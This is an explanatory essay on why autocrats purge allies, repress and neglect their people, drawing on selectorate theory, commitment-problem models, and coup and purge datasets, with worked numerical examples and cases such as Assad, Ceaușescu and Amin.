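# Structural incentives that make autocrats cruel regardless of personality

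## What does it mean to say that cruelty comes from a ruler's position?

An autocrat is a ruler whom no free election or independent court can remove. Many autocrats have killed their own colleagues, terrorised the people they govern or let them go hungry, and the usual explanation is that they were bad men. Some political scientists explain much of this cruelty by the office itself. They claim that much of it would remain if a different person held the same office and faced the same threats, which evidence could in principle contradict. They call the cause a structural incentive, meaning a reason to act that comes from the ruler's position and would apply to almost anyone who held it. For example, the knowledge that the head of the palace guard could stage a coup tonight is a structural incentive, unlike a grudge against an old classmate.

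Bashar al-Assad's rise in Syria comes fairly close to an experiment on whether a ruler's position makes him cruel. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) begins with Assad, who trained as an eye doctor in Damascus, moved to London to continue his residency and had no political career until 1994, when his elder brother, the intended heir, died in a car accident. His father brought him home, put him through a military academy and spent his own last years eliminating possible challengers. Assad became president in July 2000. Eleven years later his forces fired on protesters, and the war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people. This history fits the view that the presidency turned an eye doctor into a mass killer, but a single case can't rule out character as the explanation, since Assad grew up in a dictator's house and other Syrians in high posts defected when the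 shooting began.

Comparing regimes gives only weak evidence that a ruler's position causes cruelty. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) reports that dictatorships govern roughly 40 per cent of the world's countries and have committed nearly 85 per cent of mass killings by governments since the fall of the Berlin Wall. If the 40 per cent share had held for the whole period (it was probably higher at the start), the rate per country would be more than eight times that of other governments. The office could explain this difference, but so could violent men being better at winning power in dictatorships, or poor and war-torn countries producing both dictators and massacres.

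### Three outcomes

The word "cruelty" covers at least three outcomes, and a good explanation of one may be useless for the others.

Some autocrats kill their allies. A purge removes members of the ruling elite by dismissal, arrest or killing, and its victims are people who were close enough to power to take it. Any structural explanation of purges has to include what those people could have done to the ruler.

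Repression is the use or threat of force by a state against people under its rule, to deter or prevent opposition. Most of its victims command no troops and have no access to the palace. Students or farmers might threaten a ruler only if they gathered in large numbers, such as a hundred thousand in the capital. So an explanation of why rulers repress them has to address crowds and how little a ruler knows about who would join one.

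A ruler can neglect people without being afraid. They die of hunger, cold or disease because he spent the money on something else. Selectorate theory offers one explanation for why he valued their survival so little. It traces harsh rule to the small number of supporters an autocrat depends on.

The three can lead to one another, as they did in Romania, where years of neglect brought out protesters and gave Nicolae Ceaușescu a reason to shoot. Svolik describes how nearly a decade of severe shortages of essential goods under Ceaușescu's austerity programme ended in riots in Timișoara in December 1989. Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn the rioters, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days Ceaușescu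 was under arrest. A firing squad shot him and his wife after a summary trial.

### How autocrats fall, and what happens to them

Ceaușescu's end was not typical of how dictators lose power, though it fits the popular picture. Svolik looked at every authoritarian leader who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by non-constitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, including those not carried out by soldiers, such as Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Coups are still the most common exit when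 he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year.

The count covers only the threats that succeeded, not all the threats a ruler faces. If repression works, few uprisings will remove a ruler, and the figure of 32 will understate how much autocrats have to fear from the public. The same objection applies to coups, since purges presumably stop some of them, though insiders still removed rulers 205 times.

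This matters more because rulers whose opponents force them out often cannot retire safely. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, recorded what happened to leaders in the year after they left office, using a dataset of 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Of those who left according to their country's rules, 8 per cent suffered exile, prison or death. Of those whose opponents removed them in breach of the rules, 80 per cent did: 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison and 18 per cent lost their lives (the sum differs because of rounding). Goemans suggests that this treatment also comes from the new ruler's position, since a man who has just seized power by force wants to make it hard for his predecessor to gather supporters and do the same to him.

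Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, in *Introducing Archigos* (2009), found the same pattern in an expanded dataset covering 1875 to 2004. When domestic forces ousted a leader irregularly, the leader escaped punishment only about a fifth of the time.

These data include democracies, which presumably supply a large share of the safe retirements, so 8 per cent is a poor guide to the risk an autocrat would run by retiring. The figures also count exile, which can be comfortable. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls it a historical "golden parachute". Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier went to the French Riviera. Counting only prison and death halves Goemans's figure for irregular exits, to 40 per cent.

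Other counts vary with the group of rulers. Personalist dictators personally control appointments, policy and the security forces rather than sharing control with a party or an army. Two-thirds of them end up in prison, in exile or dead after losing power, according to Brian Klaas's essay on Marcel Dirsus's book *How Tyrants Fall*. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) gives lower figures for sub-Saharan rulers who have lost power since the end of the Cold War: 23 per cent went into exile, around 8 per cent went to jail, and 5 per cent were killed by their opponents.

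### The commitment problem

If both sides stand to lose so much, why do a ruler and his colleagues not just agree to leave each other alone?

A ruler and the general who commands the troops around the capital both do well while their arrangement lasts, but the general could seize the palace and the ruler could have the general arrested. Each would willingly promise not to, and each would gain if the other believed him. But no court will punish the ruler for breaking his promise, and a general who seized power would soon appoint the judges himself. This is a commitment problem, a situation in which two sides would gain from a promise that neither can trust the other to keep. Svolik traces it to two features of dictatorship: no independent authority can enforce agreements among the powerful, and disputes can always be settled by violence.

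A ruler can have reason to arrest a general he thinks is probably loyal. Suppose, for illustration, that he values the general's continued cooperation at 10 and losing power in a coup at 0. He values arresting the general first at 7, because he would lose a capable commander and frighten the others. If *p* is the probability that the general is about to attempt a coup, waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*), so arrest becomes the better choice once *p* passes 0.3. The general can make the same calculation about the ruler. He also knows that the ruler is making it, which makes him more nervous, and the ruler knows that he is nervous.

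If the loser of a coup could instead count on a safe retirement worth 4, waiting would be worth 10(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 10 − 6*p*, and the ruler would do better to wait until *p* passes 0.5. The figures on exile, prison and death matter because the worse a ruler's fate after losing power, the weaker the suspicion needed to make acting the better choice.

Precautions against a coup can increase the risk of violence. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) uses the commitment problem to explain why African rulers shut whole ethnic groups out of government at the risk of civil war. According to a summary of his later book by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, members of a ruling coalition place their own people in the security services because none of them can credibly promise not to stage a coup. Each appointment is defensive, but to the other members it looks like preparation for a coup,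 which gives them a reason to strike first.

Something similar seems to have happened in Uganda in 1978. According to Goemans, the economy was collapsing and the army was restless when President Idi Amin began to purge his inner circle, above all his long-time deputy General Idris Mustafa Adrisi, who commanded the armed forces. Adrisi had a highly suspicious car accident, and his supporters in the army, including two regiments, then rose in open revolt. Amin's side crushed them, the survivors fled into Tanzania, and the soldiers Amin sent after them started a war that drove him from power the next year. Tanzanian troops found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where no fighting had taken place. Their commanders concluded that these were mutineers whom Amin's men had executed and dumped to look like battle casualties. It is unclear whether Adrisi had been planning a coup, but the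 revolt came after Amin moved against him.

### An old idea

Xenophon described the same danger in *Hiero*, an imagined conversation, written in the fourth century BC, between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse. Simonides supposes that tyrants enjoy life more than other people, but Hiero tells him that they spend it afraid. Other people feel safe once they are inside the city walls, he says, but a tyrant has to be most careful inside his own palace, and no truce can ever make him confident. Svolik's count of 205 coups, taken as a share of a larger total, measures how common that danger is.

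Hiero also understands the enforcement problem fairly well. When Simonides objects that soldiers on campaign post sentries and sleep soundly, Hiero answers that the laws stand guard over those sentries. A tyrant's guards work for hire, and they could earn more in a moment by killing him than by years of service. So he fears the brave, the wise and the upright, gets rid of them, and has to govern with whoever is left. Simonides asks why no tyrant has ever given up his rule, and Hiero replies that a tyrant cannot, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed.

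Book V of Aristotle's *Politics* lists the traditional methods a tyrant uses to stay in power: cutting down prominent men, banning clubs and common meals, planting spies, setting friends against one another, and keeping his subjects too poor and too busy to conspire. Xenophon's Hiero likewise expects needier people to be humbler. Poverty of this kind is a deliberate means of keeping people docile rather than a result of neglect.

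Aristotle then described a second method, which gets less attention and is hard to reconcile with any strong version of the structural claim. The tyrant can behave like a king by accounting for public money, living moderately, honouring merit, and leaving punishment to officers and courts. He behaves differently in the same position, since he must still keep enough power to rule without consent. If both methods work, a ruler's position limits his options but doesn't determine which one he chooses.

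Machiavelli, in *The Prince*, written around 1513, added that the pressure varies from one ruler to the next. A hereditary prince has "less cause and less necessity to offend" because his subjects are used to his family. A new prince, Machiavelli wrote, cannot avoid a name for cruelty, since new states are full of dangers, though he should still act with prudence and humanity. Aristotle had thought nearly the opposite about tyrants. He said their heirs grew soft and lost power almost at once. Machiavelli may have been describing a long-settled dynasty, and Aristotle a strongman's son. Modern data support Machiavelli on the narrower point about new rulers. Goemans and colleagues found that a leader who came to power irregularly was over three times more likely to lose it that way.

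### What the claim leaves open

Explaining a murder by the murderer's incentives does not excuse it. Autocrats mostly sought the office, and they often created the danger they cite. Hiero, the tyrant in Xenophon's dialogue, cannot retire because of what he has already done. As a tyrant, he also has every reason to say that his position left him no choice.

A ruler's character still matters under this claim. Machiavelli's hereditary prince is safe unless "extraordinary vices" make people hate him. In the example of the general, two rulers with the same information might put the chance of a coup at 20 and 40 per cent, and only the second would make the arrest. Temperament also affects who wants to rule and whether a ruler stops being cruel once the danger has passed. The size of these effects is an empirical question, and the relevant comparisons are harder to interpret than they look.

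In 1979, with Ugandan dissidents and Tanzanian troops marching on Kampala, Amin fled, and he lived out his life in comfort in Saudi Arabia. In 2011, with rebels marching on Tripoli, Muammar Gaddafi fought to the death although several states had offered him sanctuary. Krcmaric notes that some commentators have pointed to the threat of international prosecution, which Gaddafi faced and Amin had not. If they are right, the two men were in different positions, and their different choices don't show that they differed in temperament.

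## How does dependence on a few supporters reward harsh rule?

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that rulers want to stay in office, whatever else they want, and claim that two quantities explain much of how rulers treat everyone else.

The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler or some chance of joining the group that keeps him in power. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives some examples. After Richard I of England died in 1199, only the pope and 197 barons had a say in choosing his successor. In the Soviet Union, S was close to the whole electorate, because almost any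 citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also had universal suffrage, but W was very small, since he needed only the Republican Guard and his kinsmen. In Leopold II's Congo, W was the small armed force that ran the colony for him.

A ruler can reward his coalition with private goods or public goods. Private goods, such as bribes, monopolies or protection from the law, go only to supporters. Public goods, such as safety or clean water, benefit everyone, including people whose support he doesn't need.

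### How the game works

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes a game that repeats in rounds. The ruler starts each round with a budget, R. He names his coalition and announces how much he will spend on public goods and how much he will pay each member. He keeps R − M, where M is his total spending. A challenger then names a coalition, which can include members of the ruler's, and makes a rival offer from the same budget. The members of the selectorate choose between the two men at the same time.

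The ruler loses office only if fewer than W members of his own coalition stay with him and at least W of the challenger's picks back the challenger. The winner pays out what he promised for that round. The loser leaves the game, and a new challenger appears in the next round. A ruler who survives gets R − M plus the value he places on holding office itself, and a ruler who loses gets zero.

A supporter who defects to a challenger risks being dropped later. The challenger needs W people to take power, but they cannot trust him to give them a permanent place afterwards, which is a version of the commitment problem. In the model, each member of the selectorate has some personal affinity with each candidate, through friendship or shared ideology for example. Everyone knows how close they are to the present ruler, who has already filled his coalition with the people closest to him. They learn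 how close they are to the challenger only once he is in office, when he picks the W people closest to him from the S members of the selectorate. Until then, each member has the same chance of being picked, W/S.

### An example with a selectorate of 1,000

Suppose that S is 1,000 and the ruler has $1,000,000 a year to spend. If he spent it all on clean water, the water would be worth $20,000 a year to each person in the country. This ratio comes from a smaller example by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Suppose also that supporters look two years ahead and care equally about both years, and that whoever rules next year will pay what the present ruler pays.

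When W = 10, a challenger can offer ten people $100,000 each this year, far more than the water is worth to them. But next year each defector will have only a 10/1,000, or 1 per cent, chance of a place in his coalition. If the present ruler pays each supporter *g* a year, staying loyal is worth 2*g* over the two years and defecting is worth 100,000 + 0.01*g*. The two are equal when *g* is about $50,250. So the ruler can keep all ten supporters for about $502,500 a year, roughly half of what a challenger would offer them. He has about $497,500 left over and gives nothing to anyone outside the coalition.

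When W = 500, a defector's chance of a place next year rises to 50 per cent. If private payments were the only option, a challenger could offer each supporter $2,000, and the ruler would have to pay each about $1,333. That would leave him a third of the budget instead of half, because less loyal supporters cost more to keep.

But private payments would be a mistake with a coalition this large, because a challenger could promise clean water, which is worth $20,000 to each supporter, instead of a $2,000 payment. In this example, public goods become the better offer once the coalition has more than 50 members. They also remove the penalty for defecting, since a defector who loses his place next year will still have clean water. The ruler therefore has to match the challenger's whole offer and keeps nothing for himself.

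In the published model, supporters want some of each kind of good, so rulers provide a mixture, but the conclusions are similar. When W is small, rulers favour private goods, and when W/S is small, they can keep supporters loyal while giving them less. A ruler who could design his own institutions would therefore choose a small coalition and a large selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give rigged elections with universal suffrage as the typical example.

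They also argue that bad policy often helps an autocrat politically, and that leaders who bring poverty and misery stay in office much longer than those who make their countries richer. The example supports only part of this. If the ruler with ten supporters spent their $502,500 on water instead, each would get about $10,000 worth of water rather than $50,250 in cash, and a challenger could buy their support. However, he could spend the other $497,500 on water without losing any of them. The model predicts that he won't because it assumes that rulers would rather keep the money. Dependence on a few people lets a ruler neglect everyone else and limits how generous he can be, but a decent ruler could still spend about half the budget on the public.

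### Why a small coalition makes repression pay

So far this is a theory of neglect. The ruler in the game cannot hurt anyone, and his supporters can only switch sides.

Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues briefly state in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2005) that oppressing citizens and confiscating their wealth fit the incentives of small-coalition systems, because the ruler and his supporters enjoy great special benefits for as long as they keep their positions. The numbers in the example show why this might be so.

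Suppose a protest movement will bring the ruler down unless he crushes it, which would cost him $200,000 in lost trade and foreign aid. If he has ten supporters, he comes out well ahead by crushing it because he protects an income of $497,500 a year, but if he has 500, he has no surplus to protect, only his liking for the job. The model also values losing office at zero, which is too high for an autocrat who would face prison or death. That risk gives him a reason to pay even more to stay in power.

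A ruler with a small coalition also knows that the public has more reason to rebel, because people would gain a great deal from changing the system. In the example, a change from W = 10 to W = 500 would take an ordinary person from nothing to $20,000 a year.

The ruler needs others to carry out the repression. A security chief who belongs to the coalition of ten receives $50,250 a year and has a 1 per cent chance of getting it back under a new ruler, so he has nearly as much reason as the ruler to give the order to fire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that in extreme cases a defector also risks his life. An official in a large-coalition system risks less by refusing an order, since he would get most of the same government benefits under any ruler.

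This reasoning applies better to commanders than to conscripts. Ordinary soldiers in a small-coalition regime are usually outside the coalition and share the public's shortages. Ceaușescu's army, for example, refused to keep shooting in 1989.

Large coalitions restrain rulers in another way if power really changes hands. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a leader gains little by harshly suppressing a rival who may soon take office and could then do the same to him.

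### A test on human rights

The 2005 study tested which features of democracy are associated with less state violence, using data from 1976 to 2001. It measured violence with the Political Terror Scale, which grades each country every year from 1, where torture is rare and nobody goes to prison for their views, to 5, where terror reaches the whole population. It measured institutions with Polity IV, a dataset that scores how countries choose their leaders, how far other institutions constrain the executive, and how openly parties compete. The study then tested how well a country's institutions predicted its terror score five years later, controlling for its current terror score, war, population and, in some versions, income. The main regressions covered 1,384 country-years, or 900 with income included.

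Reaching the top level on the separate measures of democracy taken together, and above all having full competition between parties, predicted less terror later. Neither a country's overall democracy score nor passing the usual threshold for being called a democracy significantly predicted later terror. Mean terror scores dropped sharply only at the highest of the six levels of party competition. From none to full, they were 3.15, 2.98, 3.00, 3.11, 2.76 and 1.58. More than 93 per cent of cases with full multiparty competition fell into the two grades with the least terror. Countries with a fully constrained executive but without full competition averaged 2.77, while those with both averaged 1.51.

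Elections alone did not help. Countries that held competitive elections for leader but restricted parties or put few constraints on the executive tended to have worse records later. That fits selectorate theory fairly well, since an election can give everyone a nominal chance of joining the coalition without making the ruler depend on more people.

The study is weaker evidence about autocrats than it first appears. It measured features of democracy, not W. Two of the lower levels on its party competition scale are also called "repression" and "suppression", so part of the relationship with state terror may be built into the measure. Most of the improvement comes at the very top of the scale. Below that, the average hardly changes, although these countries presumably had coalitions of very different sizes. The scores don't fall gradually as party competition grows, as they should if a smaller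 coalition always meant harsher rule. The averages suggest that escaping autocracy altogether matters a lot, but they give little reason to expect a dictator with a somewhat wider coalition to be less violent.

*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023), another test by some of the same researchers, found that public goods and freedoms decline significantly the longer a leader is in power, while private goods make up a growing share of the rewards. These effects are smaller than those of coalition size. A leader's fixed character could not explain such a decline within a single reign. But a long reign could change his character, and harsh leaders may last longer.

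### The dispute over the statistics

The 2003 book supported the theory with many regressions on taxes, growth, health, education, civil liberties and corruption. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that many of those results came from a statistical mistake.

W and democracy are hard to separate in the data. The book's measure of W comes largely from the components of a democracy score, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. If both are associated with better public health, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to each. The book's regressions included only the part of the democracy score that W and S did not predict, so everything that W and democracy had in common counted as an effect of W. Clarke and Stone showed that this gives the estimate for W exactly the same bias as leaving democracy out.

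When Clarke and Stone put the actual democracy score back in, 33 of 70 results no longer supported the theory. In 28 of these the effect was no longer statistically significant, and in the other five it was significant in the opposite direction. One of those five was government spending, which was now lower with larger coalitions. The book's estimate was that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years of life expectancy compared with the smallest, which Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too high. Civil liberties is one of the outcomes they re-examined that is closest to repression, and the estimated effect of coalition size (W) on it shrank by at least 95 per cent. The effect on political rights also shrank greatly but remained significant.

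Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the statistical criticism and ran new tests without the faulty method, controlling for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size had the predicted effect, and a statistically significant one, for 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

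Much of the disagreement is about what it means to hold democracy constant. Clarke and Stone controlled for a full democracy score, which shares components with W, so they may have removed some of the effect they were looking for. But the original authors had said that W mattered even after controlling for democracy, and nearly half of the corrected results did not support this. A narrower claim remains plausible, that the parts of democracy that make leaders answer to many people do more than the other parts. It fits the 2005 results on party competition, but it is still mostly about the difference between democracies and all other regimes.

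### Can anyone count an autocrat's coalition?

To explain why one autocrat is crueller than another, researchers have to measure W and S in autocracies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues admitted that their 2003 measures were crude. W could take only five values and S only three. On a scale from 0 to 1, India's W score was 0.75, the same as that of the Soviet Union in 1990, Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, and the United States for most of the period before Ulysses Grant's presidency.

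Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), doubt that better scores would solve the problem. They question the value of the two concepts in countries with no formal rules for replacing a ruler, or with rules that nobody follows. They also object to the measurements, including those behind the book's findings on how long rulers stay in power, and to the restrictive assumptions of the 2003 version. They conclude that the theory is an imprecise tool for understanding authoritarian rule.

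Selectorate theory's prediction for the Soviet Union depends on how the selectorate is defined. If it was nearly every adult, W/S (the winning coalition's share of the selectorate) was close to zero, and Soviet leaders should have had extremely loyal colleagues. If it was a few hundred senior party officials, W/S was much larger, and a defector had a fair chance of keeping his place in the coalition. Leonid Brezhnev and his allies evidently thought their chances were good when they removed Khrushchev in 1964. Because the theory can predict either loyalty or defection for the same country, it is difficult to refute unless its users settle the definition in advance.

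Newer measures are meant to do that. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a measure of W from V-Dem, a large database of expert judgements about political systems. They compared how well it and eight standard measures of regime type predicted 30 government policies. The new measure generally did better, even among non-democracies alone. The theory most needed that comparison, but two of its inventors ran the test, and it concerned public and private goods in general. Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, use ethnic groups instead. They measure S by adding up the population shares of the groups that do not suffer political discrimination, and W by adding up the shares of the groups represented in power. This is a natural choice for countries where politics follows ethnic lines, but a whole ethnic group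 is usually much larger than the set of people a ruler needs.

*Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 1,000 country experts, who were asked which groups had kept each of roughly 2,000 regimes in power between 1789 and 2020. Autocracies had smaller and less varied coalitions than democracies on average, but their coalitions differed considerably from one autocracy to another, and formal institutions explained only part of the difference. Inferring coalition size from institutions, as the 2003 book did, therefore introduced a lot of error. This error can hide a real effect, so the weak results among autocracies do not show that coalition size is unimportant there.

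### Which threat is worse?

*Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reports from new data that regimes with larger and more diverse coalitions last longer, even among autocracies. With the number of supporters held constant, the predicted chance that an otherwise average regime will break down in the next year falls from about 10 per cent with one supporting social group to less than 4 per cent with ten or more. These findings are puzzling because in selectorate theory a ruler does best with a small coalition.

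Part of the answer is that a regime can outlast its ruler. The Soviet system survived Khrushchev's removal by 27 years. A wide coalition might have served the system well even if it reduced the ruler's income or led to his removal. Kiflemariam and Knutsen also found that a larger coalition seems to lower the risk of a popular uprising but not the risk of a military coup.

Smith (2022) builds this distinction into the theory. A leader who thinks revolution is the main danger should expand his coalition, making the country more democratic, while one who thinks a coup is the main danger should shrink it. A ruler who fears the public can therefore bring more of it into the coalition instead of shooting at it. Fear of his own colleagues pushes him towards a small coalition, which makes office most valuable and repression most useful to him. In Svolik's count, insiders removed more than six times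 as many autocrats as popular uprisings did. If rulers judge their dangers by that record, most will have more reason to narrow the coalition than to widen it, and they can narrow it only by getting rid of people who already hold some power.

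## Why do autocrats purge their own allies?

An ally strong enough to keep a ruler in power is usually strong enough to help remove him. A ruler needs ministers to run the country and generals to protect him, so he gives them offices, money and soldiers. They expect to keep what he has given them, and they hold him to this mainly by threatening a coup. He gains if he can weaken that threat without provoking a coup.

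### Taking power in small steps

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models this bargain. The ruler can respect the agreed division of power or try to take more, for instance by giving a regiment to one of his own men. His allies see only imperfect signs of what he is doing. They can respond with a coup, but a coup becomes less likely to succeed as he gets stronger.

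Suppose an ally's place is worth 6 to him while the ruler keeps their bargain, and 4 if the ruler breaks it by taking control of all appointments. A successful coup would give the ally 10 and a failed one 0. At first a coup has an even chance of succeeding, so attempting one is worth 5. If the ally were certain that the ruler was breaking the bargain, he would rebel, since 5 is more than 4. But if he thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance of this, waiting is worth 5.2, so he waits. Once the ruler controls appointments, a coup might have only a 35 per cent chance of succeeding, which makes it worth 3.5. By then the ally knows the ruler has broken the bargain, but he doesn't rebel because a coup is worth less than the 4 he gets by keeping his place.

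Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten him, and established once they can't. The most dangerous time for a ruler is presumably in between, when he has given his allies a reason to rebel and they are still able to. A purge can be one of the steps by which he takes power, or a result of earlier steps, because a ruler who has been cheating his allies has good reason to suspect they have noticed.

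### Which coalitions hold together?

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a simpler model in 2008 in which nobody hides anything. Each member of a ruling group has a known amount of power. Any set of members with more power than the rest combined can eliminate the rest, and the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power. No member can make a binding promise not to eliminate others later.

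*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) gives an example in which a group of two lasts only if its members are equally powerful, because otherwise the stronger eliminates the weaker. Three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are safe. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because he would then be alone with someone stronger.

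If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, he is stronger than any two of the others combined, so no group of three that includes him can last. The other three have a combined power of 12, which is enough to eliminate him, and they do so because they know they will be safe together afterwards. Eliminating him raises the weakest member's share of the spoils from 14 to 25 per cent.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare the man with a power of 10 to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief whom his colleagues arrested and killed within a year of Stalin's death. Gehlbach and colleagues add a fifth member with a power of 20 to represent Stalin, which makes the group stable. The other four have a combined power of 22, enough to remove Stalin, but the man with 10 won't take part because without Stalin he would be the next victim.

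These men don't need to be cruel, or even frightened, to carry out the purge, because wanting a larger share is enough. But the model assumes that everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is and that the winning side takes no risk. Real conspirators have to guess at each other's strength, and they can be killed if they guess wrong.

### Do rulers strike when they are in danger or when they are safe?

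Generals are most able to hit back against a purge when a coup looks likely, which is also when it may seem natural for a ruler to purge them. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, the elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters had control of the country within 17 hours.

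Many purges are public, although Svolik's model relies on secrecy. Saddam Hussein announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his uncle at a party meeting. If the rest of the elite can see a purge happening, they must have a reason other than ignorance for putting up with it. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, uses such cases to argue that rulers purge when the elite is temporarily weak.

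In Sudduth's model, the elite compares its chance of a successful coup now with its chance later. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent now but would recover to 40 per cent next year. The ruler can then halve next year's chance with a purge, and the elite will accept this because its chance next year will be no lower than it is now. A larger purge would make an immediate coup the better choice. If the elite is already as strong as it will ever be, it won't accept any purge.

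To test this, Sudduth collected news reports on 438 rulers in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. They purged officers or security officials in 320 of 3,200 years of rule, or one year in ten. Sudduth then estimated each ruler's yearly risk of losing office to a coup and compared it with his country's normal level. Purges were more common when the risk was below normal. In the main estimate, the odds of a purge were about 11 per cent higher when coup risk was one percentage point lower, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 11 per cent. Countries with a higher normal risk of coups also had fewer purges.

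Rulers who came to power in a coup began with about a third of other new rulers' odds of being overthrown, and about three times their odds of purging. A successful coup shows that the new ruler has enough armed men on his side, so few people want to challenge him at first. These rulers' greater tendency to purge faded after about six years. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him and Nimeiry had him executed.

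Even if men who seize power by force are more violent to begin with, Sudduth argues, that would not explain why the difference fades. Running out of rivals does not seem to explain it either, since rulers who had purged more often in the past were, if anything, more likely to purge again. Character may still matter, because this finding could mean that some rulers are quicker to purge than others in the same position.

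The measurements are also rough. Sudduth estimated coup risk from factors such as income, military spending and time in office, so the estimates may not match what the ruler believed. The coding left out dismissals that seemed to be for incompetence, which required judging motive. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers often lump purges together with ordinary reshuffles, and that it isn't always clear which moves are punishments.

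Even so, the two explanations are more compatible than they first appear. In Sudduth's account, the ruler fears a future coup, so he purges the elite while they are temporarily weak. If they could never threaten him, a purge would have drawbacks and no benefit.

### After a failed coup

A ruler who has just survived a coup attempt has both a motive and an opportunity to purge his allies. He knows that some of them wanted him gone, and the plotters' defeat has made the others less willing to try. In Sudduth's data, rulers who had survived a failed coup earlier in their tenure had about twice the odds of purging as those who had not.

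*The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships over half a century. In the year after a failed coup, rulers replaced an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet compared with years without an attempt, or two to three more ministers in a cabinet of 25. Ministers in charge of defence or diplomacy and those of the highest rank, such as vice-presidents, were most at risk, especially if they were new or came from outside the ruler's party. Loyal veterans with minor posts were no more likely than usual to be replaced.

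Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reran the analysis and found that the results largely held. They also tested an estimate of coup risk, based mainly on a country's history of coups, in place of actual coup attempts. Higher risk still went with more replacements when they compared different years in the same country, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they compared different years under the same ruler. This suggests that coup risk alone may not be enough to make a ruler purge, though their crude estimate of risk could have missed a real effect.

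Purging after a failed coup may also help an autocrat keep power. *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (Easton and Siverson, 2018) found that autocrats who purged more severely stayed in power longer afterwards, while democratic leaders gained no advantage. However, a ruler who can carry out a severe purge is probably in a stronger position to start with, and might have lasted just as long without one.

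### Which allies, and what happens to them?

Rulers are especially likely to purge the men who helped them take power. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) studied 572 members of 16 ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020, including the Soviet Politburo and several military juntas. Rulers purged 31.7 per cent of the founding members but only 10.5 per cent of those who joined later. A military or security background made no clear difference to a member's risk of being purged.

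Goldring and Matthews explain purges of a regime's founders by how the founders got their power. Founders bargain for their offices while the ruler still needs them, fill their ministries with their own people, and know one another from having plotted together. Later arrivals mostly owe their positions to the ruler. Their *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) argues that rulers installed by regime-changing coups also weigh the costs and benefits of purging particular colleagues.

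Most purges in the 16 bodies did not end in death. Of the 91 people purged, 28 suffered no further punishment, 31 went to prison or house arrest, 10 went into exile, and 22 were executed. Rulers imprisoned 23 of the 46 founders they purged. Although founders were presumably more dangerous, rulers executed only 2 of them, compared with 20 of the 45 later members.

Executing a powerful man can frighten his friends into rebelling. Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. In 1979 his nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared he would be next, so he overthrew Macías and had him shot. But letting a rival go can be just as risky. Angola's President Agostinho Neto expelled Nito Alves from the Politburo in the 1970s and left him free while an investigation continued. Alves attempted a coup, during which his men killed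 seven senior hostages, and Neto then had him executed. Prison reduces both risks, since a prisoner finds it hard to plot and his friends can still hope for his release.

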